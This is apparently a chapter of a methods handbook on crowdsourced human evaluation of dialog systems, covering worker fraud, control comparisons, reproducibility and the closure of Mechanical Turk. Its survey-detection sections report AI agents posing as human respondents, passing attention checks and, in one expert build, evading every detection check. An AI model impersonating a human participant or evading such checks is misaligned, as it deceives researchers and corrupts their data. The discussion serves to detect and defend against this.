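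In a live evaluation, workers also have to write messages to the model. Some paste the same sentence at every turn or send one-word messages, which leaves the model nothing sensible to respond to. If the researcher reuses such a conversation in a static evaluation, it can distort those results too. Other workers split their attention among several chats at once.

Some people use more than one account, which gets them past limits on tasks per worker. Someone with twenty accounts can contribute twenty votes that look independent but reflect one person's taste. Workers may also hide their country to get past a location filter. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs. He concluded that many apparent bots were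 people in other countries who knew little or no English and wanted the money.

Internet addresses can reveal some cheating. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same five-minute survey to 49 people on Mechanical Turk and 50 on Prolific. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants shared the first three of their address's four numbers with another participant, compared with none on Prolific. Neighbouring addresses may mean a group is working together, but honest people on the same office or university network can have them too.

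Scripts are programs that fill in a form without understanding it. A language model can do much better, either by writing a worker's messages or by completing the whole task.

### ConvAI2: a live evaluation thrown out

Payment is not the only reason for bad work. The ConvAI2 competition had two live evaluations, one by paid workers on Mechanical Turk and one by unpaid volunteers on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. Dinan and colleagues called the volunteer round the "wild" evaluation and considered it closer to how people use chat programs.

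Many of the volunteers' conversations were senseless, offensive or unrelated to the instructions. One volunteer wrote "Bye" repeatedly, with a single "Yo" in between, and the model asked "What video games?" The volunteer rated this conversation 5 out of 5, while a sensible conversation about dogs got 4.

The ConvAI2 organizers had no systematic way to separate the good conversations from the bad in the volunteer round, so they discarded all of it. They kept the paid round and used it to choose the winner. ConvAI2 therefore dropped only the volunteer part of its live evaluation, though Ji and colleagues cite it as a competition that abandoned its live evaluation.

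Dinan and colleagues had expected volunteers to follow the instructions less closely because they weren't being paid. But payment also gives people a reason to pretend to follow instructions, so bad work in a paid study may be harder to recognize than repeated messages of "Bye".

### What simple text rules catch

A program can check workers' messages for obvious faults. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* lists five that its researchers used when workers judged replies during a live conversation:

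- The messages average fewer than three words.
- The first message contains a greeting, although the page has already sent "Hi!" on the worker's behalf.
- Several messages are entirely in capital letters.
- Later messages repeat the first one.
- At least one message contains offensive language.

The researchers removed all of a worker's evaluations after a single fault. These rules would have caught the "Bye" conversation, but they miss anyone who writes normally and then clicks at random. Ji and colleagues used a different check, described below, and most of the workers who failed it would have comfortably met the three-word minimum. They wrote a median of six words per message, compared with eight for those who passed.

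Speed would not have identified them either. In all three of Ji and colleagues' runs, workers who failed took slightly longer on average than those who passed. They may have been doing something else at the same time.

Rules about what workers type can also exclude careful people. Someone who opens with "Hello, how was your day?" breaks the rule on greetings but may still judge the replies well. Offensive language may be part of the job if workers are asked to provoke the system.

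A minimum-length rule can favour one of the models. Dinan and colleagues found that better-rated models tended to get longer messages from their human partners. If a dull model provokes replies such as "ok" and "I see", the rule will remove some of the workers it bored, and the model's average rating will rise. Researchers should count the exclusions for each model and look more closely if the numbers differ.

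### Control items and control comparisons

Besides using text rules to check a worker's writing, researchers can use a control item to check the worker's judgment. For example, they might include a conversation known to be good and exclude anyone who rates it below 4 out of 5.

Ji and colleagues point out that workers can pass a check requiring a high score for a good conversation by giving everything high scores, and say that in their experience many try this. The check may also exclude workers who judge sensibly. A strict worker who gives the good conversation 3 and a terrible one 1 would fail, even though both scores are reasonable.

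Researchers can detect bad work with a control comparison, in which workers choose the better of two conversations and one is clearly better. In ACUTE-EVAL, each worker first compared a conversation between two people with one between a person and a weak model. Li and colleagues removed everyone who failed to choose the conversation between people, as well as workers who never gave a reason for their choices.

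Workers can't rate everything highly in a pairwise comparison, because they have to pick one side. But a worker who clicks at random still has a 50% chance of passing each control comparison. If 30% of workers click at random and all the others pass, random clickers will make up about 18% of the remaining workers after one control comparison and 5% after three. Li and colleagues considered one control comparison sufficient given the cost, and said that researchers could add more to catch more fraud.

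A worker who reads the first pair and then loses interest will also pass, so it helps to hide more controls among the later pairs.

Honest workers can fail controls too. Li and colleagues tested different question wordings by having workers compare a person with a weak, repetitive model, and up to three in ten workers gave the less popular answer. Some may have been careless, but others may have misunderstood the question or preferred the model. A pilot can show which controls careful people fail, so that the researcher can drop those controls.

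### One ruined model among six

Control comparisons suit static evaluation, because a live evaluation has no ready-made good or bad conversation to show workers. Ji and colleagues solved this by having each worker talk to a deliberately bad model.

This ruined model appeared without a label among the five ordinary ones in each HIT. After every conversation, the worker rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting."

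The ruined model was simple to build. It picked a reply at random from the conversations used to train the ordinary models, so the reply did not depend on what the worker had written. It then replaced some of the words with the same number of words from another conversation. It replaced one word in a reply of up to three words, two in a reply of four or five, and four in a reply of nine to fifteen. When one worker asked "How are you?", the model answered, "I do not have a job. I have broken have a job."

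For each worker, Ji and colleagues then ran a significance test comparing the 7 ratings of the ruined model with the 35 ratings of the other five. They discarded all of a worker's data if the worker had not rated the ruined model significantly lower (p < 0.05). Someone who gives 90 to everything therefore fails. A harsh worker can still pass as long as the ruined model's scores are even lower than the rest.

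| Run | Workers | Passed | Conversations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of topic, first run | 249 | 69.5% | 1,075 of 1,525 |
| Free choice of topic, second run | 248 | 56.0% | 838 of 1,480 |
| Opening topic provided | 248 | 69.0% | 1,030 of 1,450 |

The ten models' overall scores in the two free-topic runs correlated at 0.969. This is impressive because the two groups of workers were not equally good. The pass rate dropped from 69.5% to 56.0%, which chance alone is unlikely to explain, yet the models' scores barely changed. *QAScore* (Ji, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar correlation of 0.955 between two runs of a crowd evaluation of programs that write questions.

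The filter's contribution to this is less clear. The correlation was still 0.959 without standardising the scores for harsh and lenient workers, so that step added little. But both figures include only workers who passed the filter. A fair test of the filter would compare them with the correlation for all workers, because the ten models differed so much that even noisy data might have ranked them similarly.

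The significance test may also be more lenient than it looks, because it treats a worker's seven ratings of a conversation as separate evidence even though they usually rise and fall together. If a worker picks one random level for each conversation and gives all seven ratings close to it, the ruined model will get the lowest level one time in six, and the worker will then probably pass. A stricter design could include two ruined conversations, but it would take more of the worker's time.

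Detecting bad work this way uses one conversation in six on a model that nobody wants to evaluate, and the researcher then excludes between 30% and 44% of workers. Each run cost less than $250 only because workers earned so little. At $15 an hour, a 40-minute HIT would cost $10, and the same run would cost about $2,500 before fees.

### Does the filter remove dissent as well as noise?

A filter that discards up to 44% of workers might remove people with unusual opinions along with careless workers. Whether it does depends mostly on what the filter compares each worker with.

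Some filters compare workers with each other and are designed to remove those who disagree with the majority. If 60 workers prefer long replies and 40 prefer short ones, the model with longer replies wins 60% of comparisons. Removing the 40 who disagree would raise this to 100%. The filter by Ji and colleagues compares each worker's ratings only with that worker's other ratings. Workers can rank the five ordinary models in any order, as long as they rate the nonsense lower.

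Ji and colleagues also compared pairs of workers who had rated the same six models. Pairs who passed mostly agreed well (see the previous section), but the correlations for pairs who failed were spread about evenly over almost the whole range. The failed workers did not agree with each other, though they should have if they had been a minority with a shared taste.

This is good evidence that most of the discarded data was noise, but some of it may not have been. People with unusual tastes may differ from each other as much as from the majority, so their ratings would look random too. The filter may also create some of the agreement among the remaining workers, because they all rated the ruined model low. If the correlations include those ratings, two workers will agree to some extent even if they disagree about every other model.

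The test was most likely to wrongly exclude honest workers who thought all the models were bad. That opinion was reasonable, since the ordinary models' average scores in the first run ranged from about 29 to 52 out of 100. A worker who gave all six models between 5 and 15 could easily fail. Removing such workers makes the models look more different than they seemed to the whole group.

Researchers can check whether excluding workers who fail the test also removes real disagreement by calculating the models' scores from those workers alone. Random clicking should give every model about the same score. If the failed workers clearly prefer a model that the others dislike, the filter has removed a real opinion, and the researcher should report it. Workers who try to answer honestly are less likely to fail with current models, because almost any current model's output is easy to tell from scrambled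 text. For the same reason, passing the test no longer shows that a worker can distinguish between two good models.

### When a language model does the worker's job

A worker can use a language model for different parts of a dialog evaluation. If the language model writes the worker's messages, the study becomes something like a self-chat, with fluent messages that show no impatience or boredom. If it also chooses the ratings, the results contain no human opinion and may favor the wordier dialog model, as comparisons by language models tend to do.

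Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, distinguish between workers who use a language model for part of a study, such as translating the instructions or polishing an answer, and workers who delegate the entire study to a program that operates the browser. The line between the two is not sharp. Partial use came first because it needed only a chat program and a second window. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarize a text. In later work by the same group, cited by Rilla and colleagues, up to 24% still did so after researchers had asked them not to.

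Workers may find it especially tempting to have a language model write their summaries, since summarizing takes effort and models do it well. These percentages may be too high for live conversations, because typing a few casual messages takes less effort than copying them from another program. Workers are more likely to use a model to write the reasons for a choice than to chat.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 of them had noticed answers written by a language model. The signs they mentioned most often were a writing style typical of language models and unusually fast work. Of the 44, 25 removed the suspicious data and 17 rejected submissions. Nine people admitted using a language model to fill in parts of the survey.

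Fast work is a poor sign that a worker used a language model. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, suspected users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference was not significant, but it was in the opposite direction from what a check for fast work would catch.

### Can a program pass as a respondent?

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that answers surveys by itself, which made delegating the whole task a practical concern. The program passed standard quality checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. The checks included logic puzzles, instructions to select a particular answer, and "reverse shibboleths", which are questions that a language model can answer but most people can't, so a correct answer is suspicious.

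ResearchDMR objects that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a panel without being removed. Prolific and CloudResearch also check people's identity and devices, and look for suspicious patterns across many studies. Westwood's result still means that a correct answer to an attention check is no longer evidence that the respondent is human.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested 12 checks on programs and people. Their most useful step was to have 211 people take the survey in person, which showed how often each check wrongly flags a human. Some checks flagged almost none of these people, and others flagged more than 16%.

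Five checks worked well. The best one looked at typing, including its speed and regularity, the number of keys pressed and any unusual pasting. Two others used instructions invisible to people but readable by a program. Together, the five checks flagged 2.4% of the people who came in person and every commercial program that worked from simple instructions. They also caught all six programs built to avoid detection by outside experts who didn't know what the checks were.

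One expert with full access to the checks built a program that evaded them every time. The program took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that took people 8.2 minutes, and each completion cost $6.23 but paid only $1. That makes fraud unprofitable for short surveys, but the dialog task budgeted earlier pays $4.50, and the cost of running such a program will probably fall. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the checks regularly so that nobody can prepare for them.

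### How common is it?

Three sets of results published in 2026 give very different estimates. The middle row comes from Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), which describes a study led by Prolific researcher Andrew Gordon.

| Source | What counted as suspicious | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Repeated copying and pasting, or admitting to using a language model | 8% of 50 | 83.7% of 49 |
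| Retraction Watch | Text that a detection tool flagged as probably not human | Under 1% across 12 companies | About 16% of 400 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing at least one of the five checks | 6.0% of 200 | 41.0% of 100 |

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Checking for pasted text catches both people who get help with their answers and people who delegate everything. Zhang and colleagues mainly checked for programs that complete the whole survey, which may miss people who only use a language model to improve their answers. Xu and Malkin's figure for Prolific also amounts to just four people.

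Gordon's team thinks the suspicious answers on Mechanical Turk came mostly from old-fashioned scripts. These answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the modern chat programs the team tested did better than people on nearly every measure. Prolific paid for the study and made the detection tool. Westwood, who declined to take part, objects that nobody outside Prolific can check the tool.

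Despite these differences, suspicious work was far more common on Mechanical Turk in all three studies. By Mechanical Turk's last year, a dialog evaluation run there without strong checks could have contained more machine-written than human-written text. The older studies in which workers compared chat models do not have this problem because they took place before programs that generate such text were widely available.

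Contamination also changed the results. Zhang and colleagues asked people how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average answer was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among in-person participants. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a check, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which no longer differed significantly from the in-person result.

A flag is weaker evidence of cheating where cheating is rare. If the checks catch every program and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, then almost two in five of the flagged participants on Prolific were innocent, compared with about one in 28 on Mechanical Turk. A researcher using a well-run panel should therefore look for a second sign of cheating before excluding anyone or refusing payment.

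### What can detection still do in live chat?

All three sets of results come from surveys, so nobody has yet measured how well these checks work when people chat with a model. Some of the checks should transfer well, because a worker who writes ten messages produces more typing to examine than one who answers three open questions, and has little reason to paste anything. The chat page can record keystrokes and pastes, as long as the consent form mentions it.

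However, these rules need adjusting for chat. Xu and Malkin flagged people who had copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who had pasted something for every open question. The typical message in Ji and colleagues' chats had only eight words, so a ten-word minimum would miss most of them. It might be better to count how many messages a worker pasted. A single paste is weak evidence of cheating, since about 31% of Xu and Malkin's participants copied or pasted something at least once.

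Reading workers' messages is less useful for detecting machine-written text in chat than in surveys. Suspected machine-written answers in Xu and Malkin's survey had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, and covered more themes. A one-line chat message gives a reader far less evidence. Some short answers are still revealing, such as one that Rilla and colleagues received in a study on Prolific: "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do."

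Blocking workers from pasting text may backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to have used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing people to paste and recording when they do. Blocking might work better on a panel with more conscientious workers, but it may also be unnecessary there.

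Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. When Xu and Malkin tried this on Prolific, 8% of participants were suspected of using AI without the request and none with it, although with 50 people in each group the difference was not significant. The request also stopped some AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents that can operate a browser. With the request on the page, Claude refused to complete the survey in all 30 attempts and Perplexity in 23 of 30. Gemini refused with or without the request.

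The survey also asked whether the person had used AI, and the agents that finished it nearly always answered yes. In a dialog study, an honest worker could also answer yes after spending ten minutes talking to an AI, so the question should ask whether the worker used any *other* program to write messages or choose answers.

Control comparisons are still useful when workers use a language model for only part of the task. Language models easily answered the comprehension question in Xu and Malkin's survey, but only 67.4% of people suspected of using one got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. The suspected users may have had a model do the writing but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading. In a dialog evaluation, workers give their ratings by clicking, so a control comparison can catch careless ratings whether the worker or a model wrote the messages.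 It won't catch an AI agent that reads both conversations and picks the better one.

The most reliable check is to watch people work. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video sessions in which participants answer aloud, but this brings back much of the cost that crowdsourcing was meant to avoid. A laboratory could supervise a small sample of workers this way and compare their judgements with those of the unsupervised workers. If the unsupervised workers favour the wordier dialog system much more than the supervised ones do, some of them may be using language models to make their judgements.

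## Does a second run, or a different group of people, give the same result?

Removing bad work makes a study more trustworthy, but its result could still depend on who took part. A laboratory can check this by repeating its own study with new workers. Another laboratory has a harder time repeating the study because it has only the published paper to work from. Even if both get the same result, people who aren't crowd workers might judge the models differently.

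### Why scores from different papers don't belong in one table

When Ji and colleagues repeated their study with new workers, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.969. A correlation measures whether models keep their positions relative to each other, not whether their scores stay the same. It would have been 1 if the second group of workers had scored every model exactly 10 points lower than the first group did.

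Scores can shift a lot between runs. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports on laboratories that repeated earlier evaluations of machine-written text. In one earlier evaluation, five people rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories on a scale of 1 to 5, and another laboratory repeated it with five other people.

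| Who wrote the questions and answers | Original study | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.95 | 4.38 |
| New model | 4.71 | 3.85 |
| Baseline model | 4.08 | 3.14 |

Both groups ranked the three in the same order. But if a researcher compared the new model's score from the original study with the human score from the rerun, the model would seem to write more readable text than people, by 4.71 to 4.38, although both groups found the opposite.

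Five strict raters are enough to cause a shift like this. In dialog studies, differences in topic, conversation length, reply delay and the other models that workers see can also cause one.

Comparing each model's lead over a shared baseline only partly solves the problem. The new model's lead over the baseline was similar in both studies, at 0.63 and 0.71 points, but its distance from human writing more than doubled, from 0.24 to 0.53. The original raters had scored human writing so close to the maximum of 5 that it could not have scored much further above the model.

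Researchers therefore have to retest the old model alongside the new one, using the same workers and instructions on the same dates. If the old model is no longer available, they can use ACUTE-EVAL on its saved conversations. Win rates from different papers are also hard to combine, because they depend on the opponent. A model that beats a weak opponent 70% of the time may be worse than one that beats a strong opponent 55% of the time.

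### Can another laboratory rerun the study?

ReproHum, a project led by Anya Belz, set out to repeat human evaluations in language research. It identified 116 suitable papers from a leading conference and a leading journal. *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* (Reiter, 2023) reports that none of the papers contained enough information to recreate the experiment, so the project wrote to the authors. It received replies about 45 papers and the necessary details for only 15.

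Two months later, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) put the second number at 20 in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*. They also searched a random sample of 20 papers, including any supplementary files and public code, for the texts that participants had judged and the form they had filled in. They found both for only one paper.

The project then chose six experiments to repeat. Its first report, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), documented flaws in five, and a partner laboratory soon found a flaw in the sixth. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) describe the problems in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*. Some researchers had loaded the wrong system's output, some had excluded participants without a fixed rule, and some had published numbers that did not match their data.

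Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are, and only some of the flaws were serious. But Reiter points out that these six came from the minority of authors who had answered questions about their work, and who probably cared more than most about getting their experiments right. Published corrections are rare, and the journal told Reiter that it had printed one correction to experimental results between 2013 and 2022.

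Sharing code would prevent some of the guesswork. In November 2022, Urbanek and Ringshia checked the 35 most cited datasets on Papers with Code, a website that listed machine-learning papers and their software. For 31 of them, the paper described how the researchers had used crowd workers. Eighteen came with code for using the data, but only three came with code for collecting it and checking its quality. The check covered datasets rather than evaluations, but a laboratory repeating a live evaluation without the original code also has to rebuild the chat page from a description.

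A rerun is much easier when the method is public. To test their toolkit LEGOEval, Li and colleagues repeated an ACUTE-EVAL comparison of two chat models, BlenderBot and Meena. In the original study, workers preferred BlenderBot for a long conversation 75% of the time and found it more human 65% of the time. In the rerun, the figures were 72% and 68%. The rerun had only 114 responses, so each of its figures could easily be off by eight percentage points, and the close match is partly luck. It still clearly confirms that workers favored BlenderBot over Meena.

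### What happened when laboratories tried

The 2025 report by Belz and colleagues covers eight reruns of six experiments, including the one on children's stories. None involved dialog systems. The last column of the table shows how far apart the scores were relative to their average. In the report, values up to about 10 count as good, up to about 30 as medium, and anything higher as poor.

| What people judged | Judges in each study | Pairs of systems in the same order | Difference in scores |
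|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of four summaries | 7 and 7 | 6 of 6 | 1.1 |
| Which of two paraphrases is closer in meaning | Unknown, 120 and 120 | 6 of 6 in both reruns | 4.1 |
| Readability, from 1 to 5 | 5 and 5 | 3 of 3 | 25.9 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning, from 0 to 100 | 6 and 6 | 6 of 15 | 29.9 |
| Better of two summaries | 4, 4 and 4 | 1 of 1 in one rerun, 0 of 1 in the other | 33.9 |
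| Whether a scientific definition contains errors | 2 and 2 | 1 of 3 | 58.7 |

Five of the eight reruns kept every pair of systems in the original order. The other three did not, and the differences were sometimes large. In the experiment on rewritten sentences, the system that came first in the original study came last in the rerun.

The experiment on scientific definitions used only two judges in each run. In the original study, both judges found errors in 16% to 67% of definitions, depending on the system. In the rerun, the range across all three systems was 51% to 57%. When Belz and colleagues gave language models the same task, the models ranked the systems in the original order. This makes the original result more believable, and the rerun's judges may have been an unusual pair.

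Earlier reruns had reproduced the original results less well. In 2023, Belz and colleagues collected 13 comparisons of rankings from original studies and their reruns, and the order was the same in only three.

Across 26 experiments that laboratories repeated between 2023 and 2025, scores were more stable when more people took part and when they had few possible answers. Comparisons were also more stable than ratings, with an average difference of 16.35 versus 23.06. It is hard to say which factor matters most because several comparison studies also had a hundred or more judges. The safest lesson for a dialog study is not to rely on a handful of people, especially if the question takes a lot of thought.

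### Do crowd workers agree with other people?

The most direct evidence for dialog systems comes from Jurčíček and colleagues, who got consistent rankings from Mechanical Turk callers and supervised laboratory callers. Deriu and colleagues take this to mean that a large enough crowd can match a laboratory.

The same money bought four times as many crowd calls as laboratory calls, which makes a large crowd practical. Because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of calls, crowd ratings could have twice the standard deviation of laboratory ratings and still give an equally precise average. Even when the two groups agree on the ranking, they may report different success rates.

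Amazon's first Alexa Prize, a competition for chat programs that people talked to through its voice assistant, is an example of this difference between rankings and scores. Ordinary Alexa users and Amazon employees who volunteered rated how coherent and engaging the conversations were, from 1 to 5. Ji and colleagues report that the two groups' scores correlated at 0.93, but the employees' average was 20% lower. A program that ordinary users rated 4.0 might have got about 3.2 from employees. Either group could probably have picked out the best programs, but a target such as "an average of at least 3.5" would have been harder to reach with employees' ratings.

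The competition also combined several narrower measures, including topical diversity and conversational depth, into one score. That score correlated with users' ratings at only 0.66, so the choice of measures may have affected the result more than the choice of raters. Ji and colleagues caution that these correlations are hard to interpret because the organizers neither released the data nor said how many judgements they used. Neither group of raters consisted of paid crowd workers.

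Sometimes the ranking depends on the judges. Two of the Pittsburgh bus systems swapped places when real passengers replaced researchers. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rate short stories, some written by people and some by a language model. The teachers' ratings distinguished between the two kinds of story, but the workers' ratings did not, even with strict qualification requirements. The workers did better when they saw a human-written story beside the model's.

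That study is about stories, and teachers have more practice than most people at judging prose. Crowd workers may be better at judging a chat, which takes no special training. Still, the result is a reason for caution when ratings show no difference between two models, because the models may be equally good or the workers may be unable to see the difference when rating on a scale. Asking a few experts to judge a sample of the same conversations helps to determine which explanation is right.

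### What a paper should report

Researchers still leave out much of what someone would need to rerun their studies. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer machine-written texts, most commonly dialog (40 papers). They looked for 20 details and expected most studies to report 15 or 16, but the median was seven. They counted any mention of a detail, however vague, so reporting is probably worse than that figure suggests.

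About half of the papers included the guidelines for judges, 29% mentioned payment and 11% mentioned ethical review. None used a power calculation to choose the study's size. The number of judges was missing from 23%, which is only slightly better than in 2019. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found it missing from 28% of that year's rating experiments, although the two reviews selected papers differently.

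The random sample from 2023 shows which details are hardest to find. Belz and colleagues counted how many of its 26 experiments made each one clear:

| Detail | Clear in |
|---|---|
| Number of items judged | 22 |
| Number of participants | 14 |
| Number of items per participant | 13 |
| Whether participants saw a definition of the quality they judged | 5 |
| Whether they saw detailed instructions or worked examples | 3 |
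| Whether they had training | 1 |
| Whether they had to pass a qualification test | 1 |

Many of these studies probably had no training or test, and the researchers saw no reason to say so. Readers can't tell whether the researchers skipped a step or did it without reporting it, so a paper should also report which common steps were skipped.

Mei and colleagues argue that most of the important details fit into a short passage. For the comparison of two models budgeted earlier, it might look like this (the results are invented):

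> We compared models A and B on Prolific from 5 to 9 October 2026. Participants lived in the United States or Britain and had approval rates of at least 99%. They received no training and knew they were talking to programs. Each person took part once, chose a topic and wrote ten messages to each model, in random order. They then answered "Which program would you rather talk to again?" and could declare a tie. We paid $4.50 for a median of 18 minutes. We planned for 216 usable comparisons, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60% win rate. Of 373 people who started, 40 left early, 22 of them while talking to A. We excluded 117 who failed a control comparison, under a rule we had set in advance. Of the other 216, 118 preferred B, 76 preferred A and 22 declared a tie. Excluding ties, B won 61% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 54% to 67%; binomial test, p = 0.003). Our university's ethics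 board approved the study.

An appendix can hold the full instructions, the consent form and screenshots of every page. It should also give each model's exact version and settings, including any minimum reply length or delay, because a company may change a model without changing its name.

The most useful additions are the code for the chat page, the conversations, every individual judgement and the script that calculates the results. Individual judgements let other researchers try a different exclusion rule or count ties differently, which they cannot do with a table of averages. Before releasing the files, researchers need to replace worker IDs with random codes, check the conversations for personal details and make sure the consent form allowed publication.

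## Who evaluates dialog systems now that Mechanical Turk has closed?

Researchers can no longer repeat an old study on Mechanical Turk, even if they have every detail of it. Amazon stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 and told existing users that the change would not affect them. On 25 August, news broke that the whole platform would close on 30 September.

According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), workers could submit HITs until the closing date. Requesters then had until 30 October to approve or reject the work and to pay bonuses, after which the system approved any work still pending. Transaction records stay online until 28 January 2027, so laboratories that want proof of payment need to download them before then.

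### Why it closed, and what workers say

Amazon said only that it regularly evaluates its programs and decided to close this one after an assessment. Others have suggested more specific causes. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) points out that AI can now do many of the simple tasks the platform was built for, and that workers were using language models themselves. In *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, published by In These Times, longtime worker Krista Pawloski writes that Amazon had been quietly divesting for years while competitors grew. These explanations are plausible, but Amazon has confirmed none of them.

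Workers object most to the short notice. Amazon's email arrived on 27 August, which gave those who relied on the income about a month to replace it. Kauffman reports that only a fraction of users saw the announcement on the site, and that most of the workers she encountered heard the news from each other. Pawloski, who began in 2008 while on maternity leave and later worked on the platform full-time, called the closure bittersweet but not unexpected. Kauffman and Pawloski both helped organize Turkopticon, a worker-led group that collected more than half a million reviews of requesters and helped over 1,000 workers reverse mistaken suspensions. The group now supports workers on other platforms too.

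Laboratories have also lost the use of their soft blocks and lists of tested workers, because these depend on Mechanical Turk IDs, which other panels do not use. A laboratory that moves to a new panel has to test workers again and cannot easily tell whether someone took part in its earlier studies.

### How much better are research panels?

The closest substitute is a research panel such as Prolific or CloudResearch's Connect. People still choose paid tasks from a list, but the company running the panel does more than Mechanical Turk did to remove careless participants.

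Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave the same eight-minute survey to about 500 people from each of five sources, without funding from any of the platforms. They counted a participant as high-quality only if that person failed at most one of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, had a unique location and internet address, wrote nothing senseless in the comment box, and didn't describe their own data as poor.

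| Source | Remembered a colour named in the consent form | High-quality participants | Cost of each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 76% | 26% | $4.36 |
| CloudResearch | 96% | 62% | $2.00 |
| Prolific | 99% | 68% | $1.90 |
| Qualtrics | 94% | 53% | $8.17 |
| Psychology students | 93% | 53% | Course credit |

The combined measure is strict. Mechanical Turk workers did much better on most of its individual checks, and 94% selected a particular answer when told to. Nearly half failed the check for a unique location, but honest people can fail it too. Mechanical Turk workers were also less consistent than Prolific workers. When the survey repeated a question about green energy, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.54 on Mechanical Turk and 0.87 on Prolific.

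The CloudResearch participants were Mechanical Turk workers whom the company had approved, so their results show how much screening can achieve within the same marketplace. They are not direct evidence about Connect, which has its own pool of workers.

*Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025), funded by Union College, tested workers on Connect, Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Kay asked them whether they agreed with 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Someone who agrees with one should usually disagree with the other, so the answers should correlate negatively. They clearly did for 21 pairs on Connect and 23 on Prolific. On Mechanical Turk, 26 pairs had a clear *positive* correlation, even among workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%.

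People who choose the same answer to every question can cause this, because they agree with both statements. In a dialog study, they would rate the same model as both interesting and boring. A researcher can look for such contradictions if the questions include opposites. In Kay's study, excluding people who failed ordinary attention checks helped only partly. It removed 61% of the experienced workers, but seven pairs of statements still had a clear positive correlation.

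Good work was still possible on Mechanical Turk with enough preparation. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) describes a video quality test that researchers repeated five times with vetted workers on Mechanical Turk and five times with experienced participants on Prolific. Scores for individual clips correlated at 0.94 between the platforms. In *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue that requesters underestimated this preparation, and that ethical, rigorous work on Mechanical Turk was not necessarily cheaper than inviting people to a laboratory. A panel saves researchers some of that effort, but not all. By the criteria of O'Connel and colleagues (2025), only 43% of Prolific participants gave high-quality data, compared with 10% on Mechanical Turk.

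*The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting broadly for a short first study and inviting only the careful participants to the main one. Kummerfeld suggests a similar approach to replace high approval thresholds. It works on any panel that lets researchers invite people back.

### When panels test each other

Comparisons run by the companies themselves need more caution. Douglas and colleagues describe a dispute that began when people affiliated with Prolific, including its chief executive, published a study in which Prolific had the best data. The Prolific team had switched off many of CloudResearch's quality filters. CloudResearch repeated the study with its recommended setting and reported better data than the Prolific team had obtained from either platform. The Prolific team then republished its paper with a second study that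 used the filters.

Neither company was a neutral judge, but the dispute shows that a platform's settings can matter as much as the choice of platform. The same applies to Prolific's more recent study of machine-written answers. Retraction Watch notes that the study's participants had high approval ratings, so the low figure it reports for most panels may not hold for a study that admits newcomers.

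### Different panels have different people

Participants who answer carefully may still be unlike the people who will use a dialog system. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which Prolific and CloudResearch had better data but less representative participants than Lucid, a service that draws on market-research panels. Mechanical Turk did poorly on both data quality and representativeness.

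Changing platforms can change who judges the models. In Douglas and colleagues' samples, 68% of Prolific participants were women, while 63% of Mechanical Turk workers were men. The mix can also change within a platform. In July 2021, a blogger with an audience of mostly young women recommended Prolific as a way to earn money, and its participant pool shifted noticeably. A laboratory that tested one model before that month and another after it might have measured the change in participants rather than a difference between the models.

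Services like Lucid are better at finding older people, but Cohen and colleagues say these services often limit studies to about 20 minutes. The 18-minute task budgeted earlier would barely fit within that limit.

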